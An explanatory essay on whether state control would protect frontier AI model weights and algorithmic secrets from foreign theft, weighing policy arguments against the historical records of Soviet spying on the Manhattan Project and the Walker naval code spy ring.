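# How well governments have protected classified technology from spies and leaks, and what that implies for AI model weights

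## The claim that state control would keep model weights safe

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a large cluster of chips, while software adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of it and enough chips can run the model.

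Some people who work on AI policy argue that model weights would be safer from foreign spies under state control than in a private company. State control means that a government owns, runs or directs a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models. Nationalization is the form of state control in which the government takes ownership. Much of the argument depends on how well governments have kept technical secrets from determined rivals.

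### Why one file matters so much

Most stolen technology is incomplete. A spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, the machine tools and the people who know how to use them. Someone who steals model weights needs only chips and electricity to run the model. The thief would also escape the developer's restrictions on users, which bind only people who reach the model through the developer. Situational Awareness (June 2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The series did more than any other text to spread the case for a government AI project.

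In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, argue that when a rival country steals a model's weights, any lead in pretraining (the long first phase of training) drops to zero. They say the lead may even turn negative, since the thief can add its own discoveries and has not spent its own training budget.

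But running a model for many users, or running many copies at once, takes a great many chips, so Harris and Harris think a country with more computing power could still get better performance out of the same stolen model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, would do little for China unless it also learned how the model was made. He fears instead the theft of a model good enough to do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use it to develop its successors.

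Copying also leaves the original in place, so a company could have its weights stolen and go on selling access to the model for months without knowing.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models, are a separate asset from the weights and are held in code, documents and people's heads. Researchers at the labs told Harris and Harris that a single such insight might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in about ten minutes. In Harris and Harris's hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to build with public methods, chips included, might cost $1 billion with stolen ones. Aschenbrenner considers protecting these secrets more urgent than protecting weights, because the labs are now working out the methods that will later produce the dangerous models.

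A weights file is large and sits on known machines, so its owner can encrypt it, monitor the network and limit how fast data leaves the building. None of that stops employees from describing the methods in conversation or taking a job with a competitor. Measures that protect the file may therefore do almost nothing for the methods, and vice versa.

### The case for the state

Aschenbrenner starts with the labs' poor security at the time he wrote. He described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks, and researchers who discussed their work at San Francisco parties. He says companies could fix some of this alone. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He thinks private companies could probably protect themselves against ordinary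 economic espionage.

His argument for government involvement concerns a more serious threat, in which China makes stealing AI its first priority and spends billions on it. He writes that security against such an effort "will only be possible with government help". His main support is an estimate from a security expert whom he does not name. The expert estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China would still probably get the weights if it wanted them above all else, and that reducing the odds to single digits would more or less require a government project.

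This is one person's judgment, and Aschenbrenner does not give the reasoning behind it. A "government project" is also much more than "government help", which might mean that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, tests a company's defenses every month. The expert's estimate is the passage's only support for moving from one to the other.

Aschenbrenner grants that the government "does not have a perfect track record" on security, but answers that nobody else has the infrastructure and know-how. He means the legal power to vet employees intensively and threaten them with prison for leaking, military-style protection for data centers, and the NSA's knowledge of how state hackers work. He acknowledges that he has never worked inside that system and can only sketch what it would require. He predicts in *IV. The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness about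 the government effort itself, that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, with the government in charge.

A second argument for state control is about incentives. Suppose strict security slows a lab's research by 10 percent. A lab that accepts the delay alone falls behind its competitors, so none will. But the country is better off if all of them accept it, since research that is 10 percent slower but stays secret is better than full-speed research that China also gets. This is a sound reason to impose a common rule, but a weaker reason for public ownership, because a regulator could impose the same rule on private companies.

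Harris and Harris go further. After interviewing more than 100 specialists over a year, they concluded that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They rely largely on testimony. Lab insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and a former defense official with long counterintelligence experience judged the labs severely compromised. A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said they went unfixed for months. Most of these witnesses are anonymous and much of the published text is blacked out, so an outsider can't check the conclusion. It is plausible but hard to refute, since a lab that has found no intruder may have missed one.

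Harris and Harris's recommendation is more cautious than their diagnosis. Most of the energy, defense and national security people they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government would run such a project well from day to day. They would therefore keep the labs in a public-private partnership and give the state high-level supervision plus close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has criticized excessive government secrecy, takes a similar position in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He wants the government to treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, with cleared staff and government-audited data centers, but thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

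### The state's tools

All of these proposals rely on the same few instruments, which the United States developed mainly for weapons and intelligence.

A government classifies information when it restricts, by law or order, who may see it. The US uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm officials expect disclosure to cause. The label sets rules for storage and handling and exposes people who break them to prosecution, but it doesn't physically prevent theft or leaks. Private companies already have some of this legal protection. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* recounts how a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

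A security clearance is permission to see classified information, which the government grants after investigating a person's background. Advocates of state control rely heavily on clearances, but intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for Top Secret is too slow and neglects a lot of available evidence. One expert told them that investigators can miss a criminal record in one county if the person moves across the country. Harris and Harris would prefer good private background checks for their own project. A clearance is also based on a person's past and can become outdated.

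Compartmentation means dividing secret work so that each person sees only what the job requires, a principle called "need to know". Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any given breakthrough. Many physical security measures also limit access. A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building made secure for the most sensitive intelligence, and an air gap separates a computer network from the internet and from less secure networks. Harris and Harris acknowledge that such security slows work down. Weights are also difficult to isolate because the chips that answer users' questions need a copy of them. Aschenbrenner wants those machines guarded as closely as the ones used for training, but it is hard to see how a model can serve millions of customers online from behind an air gap.

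Counterintelligence is the work of finding, blocking and deceiving foreign spies. Every experienced operator whom Harris and Harris consulted told them that defenses alone would fail and that the project needed a team to go after hostile services, with offensive operations if necessary. Companies are less able to copy this than any of the state's other security tools. A firm can hire guards, investigate applicants and split up its teams, but it has no right to run agents inside a foreign ministry. Still, the state can do this work for companies it doesn't own. Arnold quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray as saying that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours.

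Espionage is covertly obtaining secrets for a foreign state, while a leak is an unauthorized disclosure to the press or the public. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, and insiders commit both espionage and leaks. A cleared contractor is a private company, or its employee, authorized to handle classified information. Contractors make it harder to contrast state and private security, because private companies build much of the U.S. military's secret equipment.

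### Nationalization in 2026

By 2026, people in American politics were seriously proposing government ownership of AI companies, but relatively few of them were worried about spies.

In March, after a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned the industry that it was inviting nationalization. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he did not think it very likely on the current path, according to Futurism. In June President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One plan would have had OpenAI donate stock to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public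 to own half of the big AI companies. These stock plans would share out money without changing who guards the servers.

Later in the year, others argued for state control on democratic grounds. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. They want the models to become open, transparent and responsive to the public, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them secret. In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for seizure without compensation. His article *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and treats seizure as a matter of sovereignty.

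The security argument did have advocates. Leicht's *Locked Down* reported in August that security hawks saw a state lockdown of frontier AI as the inevitable outcome. Leicht partly agreed with the forecast and worried about the concentration of power that would follow. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington on November 30 to treat lab security as a national security responsibility. The state could take charge of protecting the labs in this way without taking over the companies.

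Opponents also mostly argued on grounds other than security. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objected that both outright ownership and softer equity deals would damage innovation, competition and free speech. An exception is the forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which argues that nationalization is costly and that the government has not needed it to keep national secrets in other military technologies, where it is often just a customer.

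By the end of November, the companies themselves were asking for something other than state control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable systems may become. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan, noted that their earlier appeals had produced no new laws. A power to block training would let the state veto a dangerous model but leave the weights on the company's machines.

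### The objection from history

The US government, which would take custody of the weights, has lost many secrets. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which advocates of state control often invoke. Aschenbrenner's own list of intelligence operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and those files came from the vetting system he wants to rely on. According to The Cipher Brief, such files help a foreign service see who holds a clearance, who is in debt and who might give way under pressure. His list also includes the penetration of an air-gapped atomic weapons program. The objection is that if a government could not protect its own investigators' records, there is little reason to expect it to do better with files as valuable as model weights.

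The objection is weaker than it seems, because failures of secrecy become public far more often than successes do. Intelligence services also concentrate on governments, so a ministry may lose more secrets than a company and still be harder to steal from. Similarly, *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that merging the labs would probably make weights harder for China to steal but might also prompt China to try harder. Even Aschenbrenner's favorite success story is ambiguous evidence for state control. By his account, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite, and German physicists, who had a wrong figure of their own, pursued an approach that failed. But the Army had not yet taken charge of the bomb project, and the secret held because scientists persuaded one another to keep quiet.

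Counting disasters won't settle this. A useful comparison needs the details of each loss, and six questions draw them out.

1. What did the taker get? A complete working item, such as a cipher key or a hacking tool, resembles weights more closely than a partial description does.
2. By what route? An insider, a remote hacker, a careless supplier and a leaker to the press call for different defenses, and the state's tools are not equally good against all of them.
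3. How long did the theft go unnoticed? This is the time to discovery, from the first theft to the moment when the owner learned of it. Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months, so a theft that takes years to surface would come to light after the damage was over.
4. Who found it? If the owner's own security staff did, the system worked, however late. The discovery may instead have come from a defector, an ally, a journalist or the thief's own boasting.
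5. What did the taker gain? The answer might be years of saved work, or a pile of documents that nobody had the means to use.
6. Did the repair hold? Governments nearly always tighten the rules after a loss. The test is whether the next thief got in the same way.

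## Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, 1941–1950

In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. The US Army took charge in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Smaller teams worked at Columbia University in New York, the University of Chicago and Berkeley.

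The project's security officers mainly feared Germany and Japan, but they also wanted to hide the bomb from the Soviet Union, then an ally. They succeeded against Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies got into Los Alamos and several other sites, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995).

### How the Army guarded the bomb

Groves put the most sensitive work in remote places. Los Alamos stood on a mesa in the New Mexico desert, where guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. Compartmentation kept most workers from learning what they were building. The Army also hid the project's budget, gave its sites cover stories and told Congress as little as it could. Later secret programs copied these methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

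In December 1943 the Army gave the project its own detachment of the Counter Intelligence Corps, whose agents were already working at Los Alamos, Chicago, Berkeley and other sites (U.S. Army, *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*). Many worked undercover. One spent more than two years as a hotel clerk, and others posed as electricians, exterminators or gamblers (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

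Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. (The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the espionage cases "confirmed", but the Army's historians wrote "suspected".) Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a Chicago Bible college's pamphlet, which they judged harmless.

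*The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by the historians Klehr and Haynes, reports, from Russian records, that in August 1944 the head of Soviet military intelligence forwarded 3,869 pages of stolen material to one of the men in charge of the Soviet bomb. That same year, the Army's historians wrote that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information".

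### What Moscow already knew

Soviet intelligence first heard of the bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army took over the project. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British official who saw the government's discussions of atomic research. The secrecy that kept Fermi's graphite figures from German physicists also gave the Soviets a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

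Two rival Soviet services targeted the project, the GRU (military intelligence) and the state security service, which historians usually call by its later name, the KGB. From 1941 to 1943, the KGB tried and failed to recruit the American scientists on Moscow's list, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*.

American security deserves some of the credit for those Soviet failures. The FBI had bugged the house of a Communist Party organizer in the Berkeley area and heard the physicist Joseph Weinberg offer to help the Soviet Union, so the project removed Weinberg. It also fired the chemist Martin Kamen after agents saw him have lunch with a KGB officer posing as a diplomat. Kamen said they had discussed nuclear medicine, and he may have been telling the truth. Security officers didn't wait for proof, because they cared more about preventing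 a possible leak than about winning a trial.

### The spies outside Los Alamos

Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, worked on the project at Columbia and, from October 1943, in Chicago. He was a Communist, and in 1941 he probably began cooperating with Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living illegally in New York. Klehr and Haynes believe that Hiskey was the source whom Russian accounts credit with supplying samples of uranium and beryllium and nearly 4,000 pages of documents. They add that Adams stayed in Chicago at least eight times before Hiskey moved there, so some of the pages may have come from someone else.

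George Koval was an American whose Communist parents took the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU recruited him and sent him home under his own name. The Army drafted him and, luckily for the GRU, assigned him to the Special Engineering Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers who worked on the bomb, because he scored well on technical tests. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio. His information mostly concerned the production of plutonium and the polonium initiator, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction.

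Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, was the son of a founder of the Kansas Communist Party. Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of industrial spies in New York, urged him to take a job with Kellex, the contractor designing Oak Ridge's huge K-25 uranium plant. McNutt passed on plant designs. When Kellex offered to send him to Oak Ridge, the KGB wanted him to go, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and did not want to leave it.

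The British physicist Alan Nunn May worked on the reactor that Britain and Canada were building at Chalk River, Ontario. He visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and once met Groves. In February 1945 he told Soviet intelligence what he had learned, and he also gave it 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. A German physicist and Communist, he had fled the Nazis to Britain, where he joined research on the bomb and, in late 1941, offered his services to Soviet intelligence. Britain then sent him to the United States with its scientific delegation, first to Columbia and later to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. According to *The fourth atomic spy*, by the laboratory's historians Carr and McGehee (2021), he knew as much as anyone about the plutonium bomb, having played a major role in developing it. He passed the bomb's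 design, along with data on separating uranium, to Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a KGB courier.

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and soon went to Los Alamos as a physicist. On leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, at 19, he tried to contact Soviet intelligence and succeeded after some difficulty. He told his contact that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, but that since other countries would have it anyway, the Soviets should follow the work closely so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. Hall gave Moscow a second account of the plutonium bomb.

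David Greenglass, a Communist and an Army machinist, made models of the explosive parts of the same bomb. His sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg. Army counterintelligence had identified Rosenberg as a Communist, so he could not safely visit New Mexico. The Rosenbergs instead recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit safely. Greenglass reported on his work and handed over a piece of the triggering mechanism.

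Historians did not identify Oscar Seborer, another soldier in the Special Engineering Detachment, as a spy until 2019. He came from a family of Communists, and his brothers Max and Stuart belonged to the same spy ring. At Los Alamos he worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. What he gave away is largely unknown. An associate claimed he had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 KGB message described the ring as hardly used. The Soviets gave him a medal in 1964, and Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, infer that he must have supplied something important.

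In the summer of 1944 another source left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. OSTI's history also lists a source called Perseus, but Klehr and Haynes think Soviet and Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall.

### Why two copies of the design mattered

An atomic bomb splits atoms of uranium-235 or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction sustains itself only when enough material is close together, an amount called a critical mass. But the material heats up, expands and stops reacting almost at once, so a bomb has to assemble its critical mass very quickly and hold it together long enough to explode.

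The simplest bomb design uses a gun to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another to make a critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way. A gun is too slow for plutonium, because the reaction starts before the pieces have fully come together. The Los Alamos scientists therefore invented implosion, in which ordinary explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides. Squeezing makes the plutonium denser, and the critical mass falls with the square of the density, so at twice the density a bomb needs only a quarter as much plutonium. The explosives have to push evenly, and getting them to do so was one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos.

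The implosion design was especially useful to the Soviet Union because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviets could make plutonium for an implosion bomb from the low-grade ore they had, while separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have taken longer and cost more. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the lessons of atomic spying, therefore argues that the failure to protect the design undermined the effort to control the ore.

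With only one source, Soviet engineers could not easily tell whether a stolen design was accurate or the FBI had doctored it, and the program's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Fuchs and Hall worked separately, and neither knew that the other was spying, so Moscow could check their reports against each other. Greenglass, a machinist, described some of the same parts. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb almost identical to the one the Americans had first exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

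The spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to the same essay, which takes the figure from a history by Haynes, Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev. That many pages could describe much more than the basic idea of implosion, including the layout and machinery of the factories that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, where most of the project's effort went.

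### Why vetting failed

Fuchs arrived with the British delegation, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurances about its members. His Communist past was not well hidden, since it was the reason the Gestapo had been after him. Britain's mistake in vetting him gave a spy access to Los Alamos.

Former professors told Army investigators that Hiskey was "an out-and-out Red", and Columbia's laboratory took him on for sensitive research anyway. Many good scientists of the time sympathized with the Soviet Union, and the project was too rushed to reject them all. AI developers, who also recruit from a small international pool, face a similar choice.

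Koval's record should have been harder to hide from investigators. He had spent most of the 1930s in the Soviet Union, but he covered the gap with false stories and left his Moscow degree off his Army forms. The personnel system selected for technical skill and assigned him to the project, along with Greenglass and Seborer, so three of the eight spies got their access through the draft.

Compartmentation worked better than vetting, but only against junior people. Seborer probably knew a lot about the firing circuit and little about the rest of the bomb. Fuchs needed to understand the whole implosion design to do his job, so the need-to-know rule allowed him access to everything he stole.

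The agencies also kept secrets from one another. The Army did not tell the FBI about the Manhattan Project, and the bureau took a couple of years to work out that it existed, Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Both agencies were following Kamen when he went to his lunch, and neither knew about the other until their agents tried to go through the restaurant door at the same moment. Soviet intelligence was not much better coordinated. The KGB spent years trying to recruit Hiskey without knowing that he already worked for the GRU. Germany was the main target for American counterintelligence, followed by Japan and Italy, roughly tied, and then the Soviet Union.

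Groves also feared that Congress would discover what the project cost and cut off its money, or put its leaders through unpleasant investigations after the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose work *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on, lists hiding the project from politicians and the public among the main aims of its security. After the war, Groves told congressional hearings that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet spies. That is hard to prove, but it fits the Army's skill at tracing gossip.

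Better vetting would probably have caught some of these men, but it is doubtful that it could have caught enough of them. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented the infiltration, given how many Americans sympathized with communism and how large the Soviet network already was. Most of the spies acted from conviction and approached Soviet intelligence themselves. The spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees.

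### How the spies came to light

Project security removed only one of the eight, Hiskey, while he still had access.

| Spy | Began passing secrets | How the authorities found out | What became of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiskey | Probably 1941 | Army agents saw him meet Adams in 1944 | The Army posted him to northern Canada; no trial for espionage |
| Fuchs | 1941 | Decrypted Soviet cables, 1949 | Confessed in 1950; nearly ten years in prison |
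| McNutt | 1944 | KGB files, decades later | Never charged |
| Hall | 1944 | Decrypted Soviet cables, by the early 1950s | Questioned, never charged |
| Greenglass | Late 1944 or early 1945 | Gold's confession, 1950 | 15-year sentence |
| Nunn May | 1945 | A Soviet defector in Canada, 1945 | Prison in Britain |
| Seborer | By 1945 | An FBI informant, 1954–55 | Fled in 1951; died in Moscow in 2015 |
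| Koval | During the war | FBI inquiries, years after he left | Returned to the Soviet Union; never tried |

Even Hiskey escaped trial. When the Army called him up and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle, an investigator searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of top-secret notes on the project. The Army could have court-martialed him but feared a trial would reveal the bomb. The FBI's best evidence against Adams came from an illegal search of his hotel room, so no court would have accepted it. Adams escaped surveillance in January 1946 and reached Moscow.

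Venona, a secret US Army effort begun in 1943 to read Soviet intelligence cables, exposed Fuchs and Hall. The Soviets encrypted their cables with one-time pads, lists of random numbers shared by the sender and receiver. Nobody else can read the messages if each list is used only once, but Soviet staff reused some lists, which made the cables vulnerable to American codebreakers. Meredith Gardner began decrypting messages in 1946, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, and later work uncovered a report on the bomb project that Fuchs had written.

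The cables used cover names, but they also described a scientist who had moved from New York to Los Alamos, and few people fit that description. By 1949 British and American investigators had settled on Fuchs, then a senior physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and encouraged him to think that he could keep his job if he admitted it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, about eight years after his first contact with Soviet intelligence.

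In May Fuchs identified Gold from a photograph, and Gold confessed too. The KGB had sent Gold to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip to New Mexico, against its usual rule that a courier should not know two spies in the same place. Gold remembered the address of the apartment where he had met an Army sergeant, and that address led the FBI to Greenglass and then to the Rosenbergs, who were executed in 1953.

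The evidence against Hall came from the same cables, and he refused to confess. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to show the decrypts in open court, and the government was not willing to reveal them. Hall remained free and admitted what he had done only after the government published the Venona cables in 1995. The FBI held back in the Seborer case for a similar reason. A vigorous investigation could have exposed its best informant in the American Communist Party.

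Venona is a point in the government's favor, because no private company could have collected and decrypted a foreign government's cables. But it worked only because the Soviets had made a mistake, and it came too late to protect the bomb's design.

Security improved unevenly after the war. In 1947 and 1948 Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent, was Britain's liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program. Seborer went to work on sonar at a Navy laboratory in Connecticut. His commanding officer called him a security risk in 1949, but a review board overruled the recommendation, and he stayed in government work until he resigned in 1951. The reviews had found Communist associations but no sign of espionage. Moscow lost its wartime sources at Los Alamos mainly because the war ended and they went home. In 1948 KGB headquarters complained that its atomic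 spying had become unsatisfactory.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

OSTI estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union 12 to 18 months or more. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language history of the Soviet bomb, thought that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West, which implies that espionage saved two or three years. He pointed out that Soviet physicists had made good progress before the war, and that they could use the stolen material only because they were already so capable. He also thought that espionage would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

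Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the Soviets saved any time at all, because their scientists distrusted the stolen data and laboriously checked it before using it. He grants that the spying "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues in reply that checking a design should normally be easier than inventing one. This is persuasive, though the paper concedes that Holloway's estimate looks like an informed guess rather than a calculation. Haynes instead stresses the money saved, since the Americans had already tried the dead ends and the Soviets, whose country was in ruins, did not have to pay to explore them.

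The Soviet gain of one to three years mattered because the bomb was one of several causes of the Korean War. Stalin had refused earlier North Korean requests to invade the South. When he agreed in 1950, he gave the Soviet bomb as one of his reasons, along with the Communist victory in China and an American speech that had left South Korea outside the US defensive line.

The information the Soviets stole was more like algorithmic secrets than model weights. They had the implosion design by 1945, but they still had to build reactors and make their own plutonium, and they didn't test a bomb until 1949.

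### What the enemy missed and what the Army published

Historians know of no German or Japanese spy who got into the Manhattan Project. German physicists heard rumors and suspected that the Allies were working on a bomb, and Japan also heard only rumors. It is not clear how much credit the Army's precautions deserve, because they never faced a capable German effort. German intelligence in the United States was very poor. It sent much of its agents' radio traffic through a man who had become an FBI double agent almost as soon as he arrived, and the bureau decided which messages to let through. Germany also had far fewer sympathizers inside American laboratories than the Soviet Union did.

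The government also deliberately published a good deal of information about the project. Groves commissioned the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an official account, which the Army released on August 11, 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Officials reasoned that publishing some facts would make it easier to protect the rest, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss, and they expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway.

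The Smyth Report described the scale of the effort and the general methods of separating uranium. Gordin found that the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they were drafting into their own project, though it could not have served as a blueprint. He judges that Groves's critics in the government were closer to the truth than Groves was. They thought a rival would save time simply by knowing the general outline of what had worked, while Groves thought only the most advanced technical details were worth hiding. The report left out implosion, but Fuchs and Hall had already told Moscow about it.

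## The Walker spy ring and the US Navy's codes, 1967–1985

From 1967 the KGB could read American naval messages without breaking the codes, because it bought the keys from John Walker, a Navy communications specialist. After he left the Navy, Walker got key material to sell from a friend with similar access. The FBI didn't arrest him until May 1985.

Walker's thefts resemble the theft of model weights more closely than Klaus Fuchs's thefts at Los Alamos do, because a stolen key worked immediately for anyone with the right cipher machine.

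### Machines and keys

A cipher machine scrambles a message before it goes out by radio, and a matching machine with the same settings, called the key, unscrambles it. The KL-47, an old American machine, had seven wired wheels, or rotors, and resembled Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its operators took their settings from a printed key list.

The Navy sent orders to its ships in a continuous radio stream called the fleet broadcast. A ship that transmits can give away its position, so crews mostly listened and picked out the messages addressed to them. Their receiver, the KWR-37, took its key from a punched card. Every day an operator unlocked a door on the front and replaced the card, according to jproc.ca's *KWR-37 (JASON)*.

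A navy has to expect that an enemy will eventually get hold of one of its cipher machines, so the secrecy of its messages has to depend on the key. But a thief who steals the key can't read the messages without also knowing how the machine works.

By 1968 the Soviets had several sources for American cipher machines. Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer, had begun selling them technical details in 1963, American forces had lost equipment in Vietnam, and NSA defectors knew a good deal about the machines. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, reports that the services knew the Soviets had the KW-7, the most widely used American cipher machine. The services kept using it because they assumed, correctly, that nobody could read the traffic without the key lists, but they did not know that Walker was selling the lists.

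### Walker's first sale

In 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarines in Norfolk, Virginia. He had excellent efficiency reports, but his bar in South Carolina was struggling. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) reports that he photocopied a document at work that October, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. The KGB distrusted volunteers, but one of his papers was the next month's key list for the KL-47. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, could tell that the list was genuine by comparing its markings with those on NSA papers from another spy. Walker left hidden in an embassy car, with a few thousand dollars.

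*Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official US history of counterintelligence, dates the visit to late 1968. The earlier date is more likely because Walker, Solomatin and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed Walker, all gave it.

In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a Navy spy ship with a KW-7 cipher machine and its manuals aboard. Within two days a plane carried almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow. Walker had delivered a KW-7 key list earlier that month, so the KGB probably obtained the machine and some of its keys within weeks of each other. USNI News concludes that Moscow could then read American naval communications until the US changed its whole system. The history blog Station HYPO considers it unclear whether the Soviets ever used the machine and keys together. Walker denied that his spying had contributed to the capture.

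The KGB gave Walker an electronic device that could read the wiring of the KL-47's rotors. He could then supply both the wiring and the keys, so the KGB didn't depend on the Pueblo for that machine.

Walker carried papers out of headquarters as an authorized armed forces courier and photographed them in his quarters. About twice a year he left the film at a hiding place near Washington and picked up cash. At first, everything he delivered had to fit inside a soda can.

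### The recruits

Walker planned to leave the Navy, which would end his access, so he looked for someone to replace him. In 1974 he asked his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, to supply secrets that Walker said he would sell to criminals. Whitworth agreed, and learned only later that the buyer was the KGB. He reenlisted and received the highest ratings from his supervisors. Two to four times a year he gave Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film, which included key lists for several machines and data on the newest secure telephone. He earned at least $332,000 in all.

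The KGB disliked Walker's recruiting, and when a Soviet contact criticized him for it in Casablanca in 1977, he promised to bring in nobody else. He broke the promise twice. His older brother Arthur, a retired naval officer, took a job with VSE Corporation, a cleared contractor, and passed on two documents about ship repairs and breakdowns for $12,000. In 1983 Walker recruited his son Michael, a young sailor, who copied more than 1,500 documents, including some from the aircraft carrier Nimitz. Walker paid him $1,000.

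### What the Soviets could read

In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997, first published in 1989), Navy captain Esmond Smith says the Soviets could decipher Navy messages from 1967 to 1984. The Navy's early assessment was more optimistic. A month after the arrests, its senior officer, Admiral James Watkins, said the Navy had the problem "bounded".

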